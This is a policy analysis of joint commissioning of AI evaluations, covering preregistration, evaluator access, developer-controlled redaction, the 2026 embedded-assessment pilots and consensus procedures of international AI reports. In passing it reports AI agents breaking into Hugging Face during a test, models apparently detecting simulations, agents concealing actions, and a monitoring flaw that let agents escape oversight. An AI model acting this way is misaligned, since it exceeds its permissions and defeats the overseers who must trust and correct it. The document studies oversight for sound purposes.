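Preregistration means writing down the question, method and analysis before seeing any results, and depositing a dated copy that nobody can alter unnoticed. Readers can then check whether the evaluator changed the plan after seeing the results. The institutes that ran the pilot suggested both preregistration and an agreement on how to report negative results.

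In a joint commission, the sponsors and the evaluator could sign the plan and leave a copy with a third party. If the plan contains secrets, they could publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the code to check that the wording has not changed.

Sponsors will struggle to choose good settings without trying some first. UK AISI recommends testing them on a few representative tasks and using a comparable model to find out how many tokens are enough. The evaluator could do this with an older model whose score matters to neither sponsor, then freeze the settings before testing the new one. The evaluator should keep the real test tasks hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that uses blind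 test data in this way.

Even a good plan may need changes, so the sponsors should agree on a written procedure for making them. Any sponsor, or the evaluator, could propose a change and give its reasons. Every sponsor would receive the proposal at the same time and have a few days to comment before the evaluator decided. If anyone had already seen results, the evaluator would apply the change to all affected runs and publish the old and new figures together. Singapore's corrected mathematics score of 96.2%, for example, still appears beside the original 89.9%.

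The sponsors should receive the plan, any proposed changes and the results at the same time, so that none of them can exploit early access. For example, a developer that hears early about a new scoring rule can lobby the evaluator before the regulator knows about it, and a regulator that sees the results early can propose a threshold just below them.

### Leaving room for unexpected failures

The main objection to fixing everything in advance is that the evaluator may find only what the sponsors thought to look for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, and an evaluator that recorded only their scores would have missed the most important thing they did. In the 2025 agent test, some models seemed to realise they were in a simulation, which a pass or fail label doesn't capture.

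The sponsors can deal with this by reserving part of the evaluator's time and computing budget, perhaps a quarter, for exploration. The evaluator would decide what to investigate without asking for approval, within agreed limits on safety and confidentiality. Adan and colleagues report that AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations, calls for enough computing power for exploratory testing. Evaluators working inside a developer also need this freedom, and they lose it if the developer confines them to a narrow topic.

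Exploration can also produce false alarms. If an evaluator runs 20 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of finding a problem that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The evaluator should report exploratory findings separately and not count them towards the agreed threshold. If a finding looks important, the evaluator can write a new plan and test the finding on fresh tasks. No second test is needed if the evaluator sees a model break into a real company's systems. The evaluator should then stop the test and tell all the sponsors at once.

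## Getting evidence that one sponsor holds

An evaluator can follow an agreed plan exactly and still reach the wrong answer because it never saw the relevant records. In AI, the developer usually holds nearly all of these records, and a regulator that also sponsors the evaluator often has none comparable to provide.

The developer can therefore shape a finding without asking for any changes to the report. It can offer a version of the model that behaves well, supply logs from a quiet month, or suggest interviews with people who know little about the problem. It can also hand over more than the evaluator has time to read. None of this has to be dishonest, since an engineer who prepares a data set for outsiders has to leave something out and may not know what will matter.

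The other sponsors can't see this evidence. If the evaluator reports that it found no unauthorised activity, a regulator can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer didn't share the relevant logs. The evaluator may not know either. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this allegation in court. But if it is true, an evaluator invited to study one incident can't tell whether the other 79 were worse.

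*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The developer protects its code and training data, and the evaluator protects its test questions. The evaluator also needs some assurance that the information it receives is accurate, and usually has to get that assurance from the developer too.

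### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much evaluators depend on the developer even when it cooperates. The METR staff and their colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had six days on site in July and August 2026 because OpenAI twice invited them back.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers could not query the model involved, so they could not put it in a similar situation and watch what it did. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

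The evidence improved during the review. The reviewers asked OpenAI how it had put together the data sets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had limitations. Being able to question OpenAI's staff made this easier. But a less careful team might have accepted the first set, and readers of its report would probably not have known that a better one existed.

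Lack of time also limited the review. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, wrote afterwards that the output of the AI agents they relied on was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A developer that hands over everything but allows only six days to read it restricts the evidence almost as much as one that refuses some requests.

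OpenAI alone controlled what the reviewers could see, so the review was not a joint commission. If Hugging Face, the company under attack, had jointly commissioned it, the reviewers would have been entitled to Hugging Face's records too and could have checked OpenAI's logs against them.

### The contracts of autumn 2026

From 21 July to 11 August that year, OpenAI also hosted one researcher each from METR and Redwood to review the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers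 couldn't tell how much, if anything, had been cut.

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. METR then proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. A day later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

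OpenAI announced its four pilots in November. The table compares all five arrangements. The details of OpenAI's pilots come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from statements by OpenAI and Goodfire that Mowshowitz and Mother Jones quote. Reinforcement learning, in the third row, is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

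| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Relevant code, training data, training records and intermediate versions, for agreed models, periods and questions |
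| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; also its monitoring, on terms still under discussion | For the first assessment, saved versions of the model from that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
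| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally, in order to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

### Access and scope

METR can see what Anthropic's risk assessors see unless it falls into a closed category. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Apollo and Transluce can see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. The difference matters most for unexpected problems. METR's team may come across one by chance at Anthropic, while an evaluator at OpenAI has to know which record to ask for.

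Charnock and colleagues favour the more open approach, recommending that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators should also get anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, supports this recommendation. One METR employee spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring and found that changing a single setting could make AI agents' activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

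So far, Anthropic offers this access only to METR. NDTV describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, hasn't finished or didn't get permission.

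OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because the same record can be both embarrassing and sensitive. A log of a model evading a monitor reflects badly on OpenAI, and someone might also use it to learn how to evade the monitor. If OpenAI cites security as its reason for withholding the log, Apollo can't easily prove that embarrassment played a part.

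METR has more freedom at OpenAI than this suggests, but only in a narrow area. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent check on the company.

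### Interviews and attestation

Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. NPR reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a model therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in private. Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential matters through OpenAI.

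The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI attests to it (confirms it formally) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo over lunch that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks in June. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for a gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines and the June logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to attest, but not what the engineer said.

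The rule has a sensible purpose, since remarks over lunch are often incomplete or wrong, and employees may talk more freely if they don't expect to read their words in a report. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most damaging remarks. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal discourages OpenAI from refusing often, though readers learn little from a single refusal.

### Redaction and publication

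Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Redactions can still remove most of the evidence an evaluator found informative, as METR's November report showed.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert their controls and another on its remaining questions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot.

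Transluce controls the text of its own report, though OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even if they include the most worrying result of the six-week pilot. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organisation under assessment, so it doesn't provide the outside check that a second sponsor would.

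Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. They also suggest that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would undo much of the benefit of limiting redactions, because a developer that couldn't cut an unwelcome finding could leave instead. In a joint commission, an exit clause would be safer if the other sponsors still received whatever the evaluator had found before the developer withdrew.

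### Disputes over access and cooling-off

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. It will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

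This may be enough in ordinary disputes, because executives can correct an overcautious employee and OpenAI won't want a long list of refusals published. But OpenAI or its parent foundation still makes every decision. For particularly serious cases, Charnock and colleagues recommend going further. They would make one senior employee accountable for the developer's response, then escalate serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. If that fails, they recommend telling a government body.

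OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The main aim is to stop an evaluator from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues compare the cooling-off periods to a US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. They point out that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator could in some respects be less likely to pass on secrets than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

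If the restriction is long, it would be fairer to pay evaluators while it lasts, preferably from a fund the developer doesn't control. Otherwise, evaluators would have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Critics mostly compare the pilots with the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

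Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Different terms can be reasonable, since an organisation that studies a model's internal workings needs different access from one that reviews test results, but they make the four reports hard to compare. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

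OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

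OpenAI's answer justifies starting small better than it justifies the individual restrictions. Transluce now has a contractual right to access an unreleased OpenAI model's raw reasoning, which no outsider had before. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why an employee can't speak to Apollo in private. Anthropic had agreed to more open terms with METR a month earlier without waiting for a standard.

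Anthropic's terms don't remove the basic problem either, because the company still chooses its evaluators, decides their tier, and could end a voluntary arrangement that became too uncomfortable. The bank and nuclear inspectors whom Charnock and colleagues cite as precedents usually have legal authority, but their powers have limits too. A country must consent to each inspector whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposes to send, much as OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

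### What a second sponsor would change

None of these contracts gives another sponsor a say. If a regulator joined as a sponsor, it could insist that the evaluator's access not depend solely on the developer's goodwill. If the law allowed, it could also fine the developer for withholding a record, which an evaluator can't do.

Both sponsors should also get equally detailed findings. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the company had 61 pages and outsiders had a summary. If a regulator had been given only the summary, OpenAI could have disputed the findings using evidence the regulator couldn't see. The sponsors don't need identical access to the raw evidence, though. A regulator may only need the right to inspect the records behind a disputed finding.

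When the sponsors are rival developers, equal access means that the evaluator can examine both equally closely, though neither developer should see the other's code. Suppose developers A and B each have 20 serious problems, spread evenly through their records. The evaluator can examine 90% of A's records and 30% of B's, and it finds every problem in the records it examines. It will find 18 problems at A and 6 at B, so the more open company will look three times as bad. Unless the sponsors agree on equal access beforehand, the evaluator has to report its results together with the share of each company's records that it examined.

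This also affects which companies take part. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risk while shielding those that don't participate. An evaluator's notes may not stay private. A US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer facing a lawsuit like California's may therefore refuse to let an evaluator put certain things in writing, and it will be even more cautious if its regulator is a sponsor. The sponsors could agree that the regulator will use what it learns to require safeguards but not to seek penalties, except for deliberate concealment. The evaluator would then get more evidence, but the public might reasonably object to this agreement after a serious incident.

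### A shared log of refused requests

Transluce's plan to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers could become a running log that every sponsor can read during the evaluation. The log might look like this for a developer and a regulator who want to know whether the company's monitoring works:

| Request | Answer | Reason given | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All monitoring alerts from June | Granted after 9 days | Removal of customer data | None |
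| Interview with the engineer on duty on 14 June | Refused | Not on the approved list | The evaluator can't explain a six-hour gap |
| Source code of the monitor | Partly granted | Trade secret | The evaluator tested the monitor but can't rule out other flaws |

The regulator could challenge the refusal of the interview while the engineer still works there and remembers that day. If the regulator learned of the refusal only from the final report, it might be too late to do so. Recording delays also helps, because an answer that arrives the day before the deadline may be no better than a refusal.

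The log records only what the evaluator knew to ask for. If the developer never mentions a second monitoring system, nobody will request its records, and the log won't show that anything is missing. The evaluator needs an index of the systems and records that exist, and freedom to talk to staff who might notice what the index leaves out. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of cooperation. An evaluator could request everything just to appear thorough, and a developer could approve every request but send more files than the evaluator can review.

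Rivals would have to be shown a less detailed version, because even the title of a refused document could reveal what a company is working on. They could see the general category of each request and how the refusal affected the finding. A neutral person could check that the categories were accurate.

### A neutral custodian for the records

A custodian is a third party that keeps evidence, or controls access to it, for all the sponsors. It is most useful for choosing which records the evaluator sees. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work, 50 of which show serious misbehaviour. If the developer picks 200 for the evaluator, it can leave out all 50. If the custodian picks 200 at random, the evaluator has about a 64% chance of getting at least one of the 50. With 600, the chance is over 95%.

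Random selection works only if the custodian has the complete set of transcripts. The developer could leave some out before handing over the list, or its software might never have recorded them. The custodian could reduce the first risk by taking a daily cryptographic hash of the logs, which would let anyone detect later changes or deletions but wouldn't show whether the original log was complete.

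The custodian also has to keep the records safe. A single archive holding the internal logs of four frontier developers would be a tempting target for hackers. It would often be better to leave the records with the developer and let the custodian control and log who looks at them. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in American patent lawsuits. The company that owns the source code keeps it on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, where the other side's reviewers can read it but can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors likewise work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

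The custodian could also decide whether a redaction is justified. A regulator reading a redacted report can't tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or its reputation. The custodian could read the missing text and rule on it without showing it to anyone else. It would need technical staff as well as lawyers to do this, and the sponsors would have to appoint it as carefully as they appoint the evaluator.

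### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

Confidentiality becomes much more complicated when rivals share an evaluator. With one developer and one evaluator, there are two possible leaks to prevent, because each has secrets to keep from the other. If each of *n* parties has something to hide from each of the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible leaks. Four developers and an evaluator have 20, and in 12 of them one developer would learn something about another.

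METR already works with rival companies under separate contracts. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's team because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

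The wall protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents colleagues outside it from checking the team's reasoning, and METR may not notice if Anthropic and OpenAI have the same flaw in their monitoring. METR could let one or two senior people see both companies' evidence, under a longer cooling-off period, and ask them to look only for shared problems. Both developers would have to approve this, and each would want to know exactly what those people may tell the other company.

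A joint commission would also have to decide what each rival receives. If every sponsor gets the full report, each developer has a strong reason to keep its most useful evidence out of it. One solution is a common report for every sponsor, plus a confidential annex about each company. Each developer would get only its own annex, and a regulator with a legal duty to keep secrets could get them all. The developers could not check that the evaluator had applied the same standard to their rivals, so the regulator or the custodian would have to compare the annexes.

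## Writing a consensus report and recording disagreement

A panel whose members disagree can either look for wording they all accept or publish a finding that some of them reject. In a consensus report, every member, or every sponsor with a right of approval, must accept the text. A dissent is a recorded disagreement with one of the report's findings.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are recent efforts to summarise AI research on behalf of many governments. Neither involves testing models or inspecting developers, so they offer lessons mainly for the writing stage of an evaluation. An evaluator reporting on its own new test has a harder job in one respect, because it has no published literature on that test to consult when its members disagree.

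### From a summit to a published report

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedures.

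The chair picks the writers, with advice from a secretariat. For the 2026 edition, the writing team had more than 30 members, led by Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. Specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects, and a combined draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several frontier developers commented on a report about the risks of their own products. The writers and the chair decided which comments to adopt.

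Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

The secretariat collects the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits, which gives its staff some influence over how an objection reaches the chair. The UK's AI Security Institute originally provided the whole secretariat, but now shares the work with Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. According to the UK government (2025), the UK has agreed to continue its secretariat work until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

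### The chair's last word and the right to a footnote

Under the 2024 procedures, the chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. If meetings don't produce one, the chair makes "a final decision on substance of the differing views". The panel then receives a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also has the final say on the report's scope, its writers and its wording.

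No government or nominee can block a sentence in the International AI Safety Report, so it is not a consensus report in the strict sense. Suppose 31 of the 32 nominees accept that one kind of AI-assisted cyberattack is "likely" to become common within two years, and one will accept only "possible". If everyone had to agree, the report would read "possible", and readers wouldn't learn that 31 people preferred the stronger word. Under the 2024 procedures, the chair can print "likely" and add the objection in a footnote. The objector then has less reason to keep fighting over the main text, because the footnote records the objection.

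The arrangement depends heavily on the chair. Even if all but one of the nominees preferred "possible", the chair could still print "likely" and offer footnotes to those who disagreed. Thirty-one footnotes on one sentence would be embarrassing, which gives some protection, but only if the nominees ask for them. Requiring the report to print the number of objectors beside any disputed finding would protect readers better.

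These procedures formally covered only the interim version and the first full report, and the UK planned to review them before any further edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page updated in July 2025, still presented them alongside the plan for a second report. Bengio and colleagues write that they incorporated feedback on the 2026 edition "where appropriate", but their description of the review does not mention a right to a footnote. A government deciding whether to nominate someone for the next edition has good reason to ask whether that right still exists.

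### How the text describes disagreement

The procedures treat objections from the advisory panel separately from disagreement among experts in general. Reports should explain where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively, most naturally in the main text. The UK government says the interim report highlights areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent".

The executive summary of the 2026 edition takes a similar approach to one of the most disputed questions in the field, how fast AI will improve between now and 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", for example because data or energy run short. Progress could also continue at current rates, or it could "accelerate dramatically" if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

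This wording is fair to people who expect a plateau and to people who expect an acceleration, and it gives a reason for each outcome. But it doesn't give probabilities or indicate how many experts expect each outcome. It would be equally accurate if experts were split evenly among the three outcomes or if 90% of them expected the same one, and a government would want to prepare differently in each case. Bengio's foreword partly addresses this by explaining that the team used new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters, to provide more specific scenarios and forecasts.

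The 2026 edition also carries a general disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, of the governments that supported it, or even of the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it. This makes it easier for people to contribute, because they don't have to defend every page. But readers can't tell from the disclaimer who disagrees with what, and a government that dislikes a finding can point out that it never endorsed it.

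### How governments appointed the UN panel

The UN panel is closer to a joint commission, because governments acted together to appoint its members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted that August, created the panel, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they produce one summary report on the non-military uses of AI, plus shorter briefs as they see fit. Like the team behind the International AI Safety Report, they work from existing research and don't prescribe policy.

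More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, considering expertise, region, gender and nominations from governments. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest.

The General Assembly voted on the list of 40 candidates in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said was managing a leading state-owned bank. The vote was on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose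 one candidate and still support the other 39. The list included two Americans and two Chinese, so the panel had American members even though the US government opposed it.

At the same meeting, the UK's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles. They instead passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to work out the rules.

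The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Like the International AI Safety Report, it is therefore not a strict consensus report, although the panel has no single chair with a published right to decide.

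The two reports also have some people in common. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports should therefore count as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

In September 2026, the UN panel came closer to the work of an evaluator when it published a brief on a specific incident at one company, the Hugging Face break-in. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable systems. It offers a default lesson, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a graver concern, that current training methods can lead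 AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

Bengio gave a reason for this separation at an event that day, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. He distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence, where experts still disagree. A jointly commissioned evaluator could divide its report the same way. Opposed sponsors may well accept an account of which systems an agent entered and when, even if they never agree on what it would do next year.

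### Criticism of the UN panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the panel protects itself from governments and industry. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of having such a panel.

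They point out that governments appoint the members, that the panel works to a political calendar it doesn't control, and that it is unclear whether governments can filter its reports. On industry, they note that the report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They also find it inconsistent for the panel to warn about developers assessing their own models and then rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but they find that the report plays down disagreement. They add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

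The panel had already published a fairly good answer to the question about filtering. According to its FAQ, its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the UN staff who support it do not direct its scientific work. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to governments' views, but the founding resolution gives governments no right to approve the text. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government.

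Governments can still influence the panel less directly. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide at a review scheduled for 2027 whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year and will inform a meeting of governments in New York, which Mila dates to May. The members will therefore write their first full report shortly before governments that it may displease consider the panel's future. A fixed term that ran past the next two reports would have reduced this pressure.

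The panel's published safeguards against industry influence are weaker. Members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues want the public to see itemised declarations, as it can for experts who advise the European Medicines Agency. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Although these four can't outvote the other 36, the panel works by broad consensus, and their objections could carry extra weight on questions about frontier models because they may know things that most of their colleagues don't. The panel would lose some of that knowledge if it excluded them, but it would lose very little by publishing their declarations.

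Tucker and colleagues also want a clear separation between the panel and its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to put that office in charge of the secretariat because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The panel has addressed part of the problem by having its editors answer to the panel on the content of its reports and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

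### Line-by-line approval by governments

People usually compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments and gives them much more control over the text. According to Oweke, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Governments approve the summary line by line and by consensus, so a government that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others soften or drop it.

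The more governments have to approve a text, the stronger the incentive to draft sentences that none of them will object to. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of objecting to a strong sentence, and the objections are independent. If 30 governments must approve the sentence, it has a 55% chance of passing without objection. If 190 must approve it, the chance falls to about 2%. A vaguer sentence, with only a 0.1% chance of an objection from each government, would pass all 190 about 83% of the time. Real governments bargain, and their objections tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative.

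Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign company, and the two governments concerned must approve a summary. The investigators write, "The agent escaped because the developer had switched off its monitoring system for two weeks." The developer's government objects, and the sentence becomes, "The incident occurred in an environment with limited monitoring." The new sentence is accurate, but it omits what the other government wanted to know, which is who was responsible and what they did.

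Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", and Oweke writes that the procedure has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Both are expert judgements, and neither measures what the procedure removes. Researchers could measure this by comparing the scientists' draft with the approved text sentence by sentence and counting the numbers, names and causal claims that disappear. A jointly commissioned evaluator could allow the same comparison by depositing its draft with a neutral custodian before the sponsors see it.

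Letting sponsors approve the summary does less damage if the experts control the full report, because a careful reader can check the summary against it. But a busy minister is more likely to read the summary, so an evaluator whose sponsors insist on approving it could ask for the right to publish its own short statement of the main findings.

Speed is another difficulty. IPCC assessments take six to seven years, and a report on AI that took that long would describe systems that nobody used any more. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, even at the slower rate, the length would grow more than 1,000-fold in six years.

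### The Oxford proposal for two-thirds votes

In April 2025, before the General Assembly had settled the UN panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for an Oxford University research programme. They recommended an elected council of 40 countries alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to governments or industry. This would let governments change the panel's text without giving each of them a veto.

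The experts would write the annual report by consensus and would normally include every credible position on a disputed issue. The council could then change the wording only by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. A country that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote, much as a country can sign a treaty with a reservation about one paragraph. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds vote if necessary.

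With 40 countries voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so one unhappy government could no longer weaken a sentence by holding out. But the final report would also need 27 votes, so 14 countries could block it. They might threaten to do so to win changes that would never have attracted 27 votes on their own. The council would be safer from this pressure if the experts' text took effect automatically after a deadline unless 27 countries voted to change it.

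Under the proposal, groups of experts would also publish preliminary versions of their own reports, on subjects such as AI's capabilities and risks, before the annual report came out. Outsiders could then see whether a clear finding in one of those reports had become vague in the annual one. This would discourage governments from weakening the text, even in a scheme that required unanimity.

The General Assembly instead created a panel of 40 individuals with no council of governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any means for governments to influence it. This panel is freer than the one Morse and colleagues proposed, but governments have no formal way to record that they accept or reject a particular finding.

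### Weak wording and government acceptance

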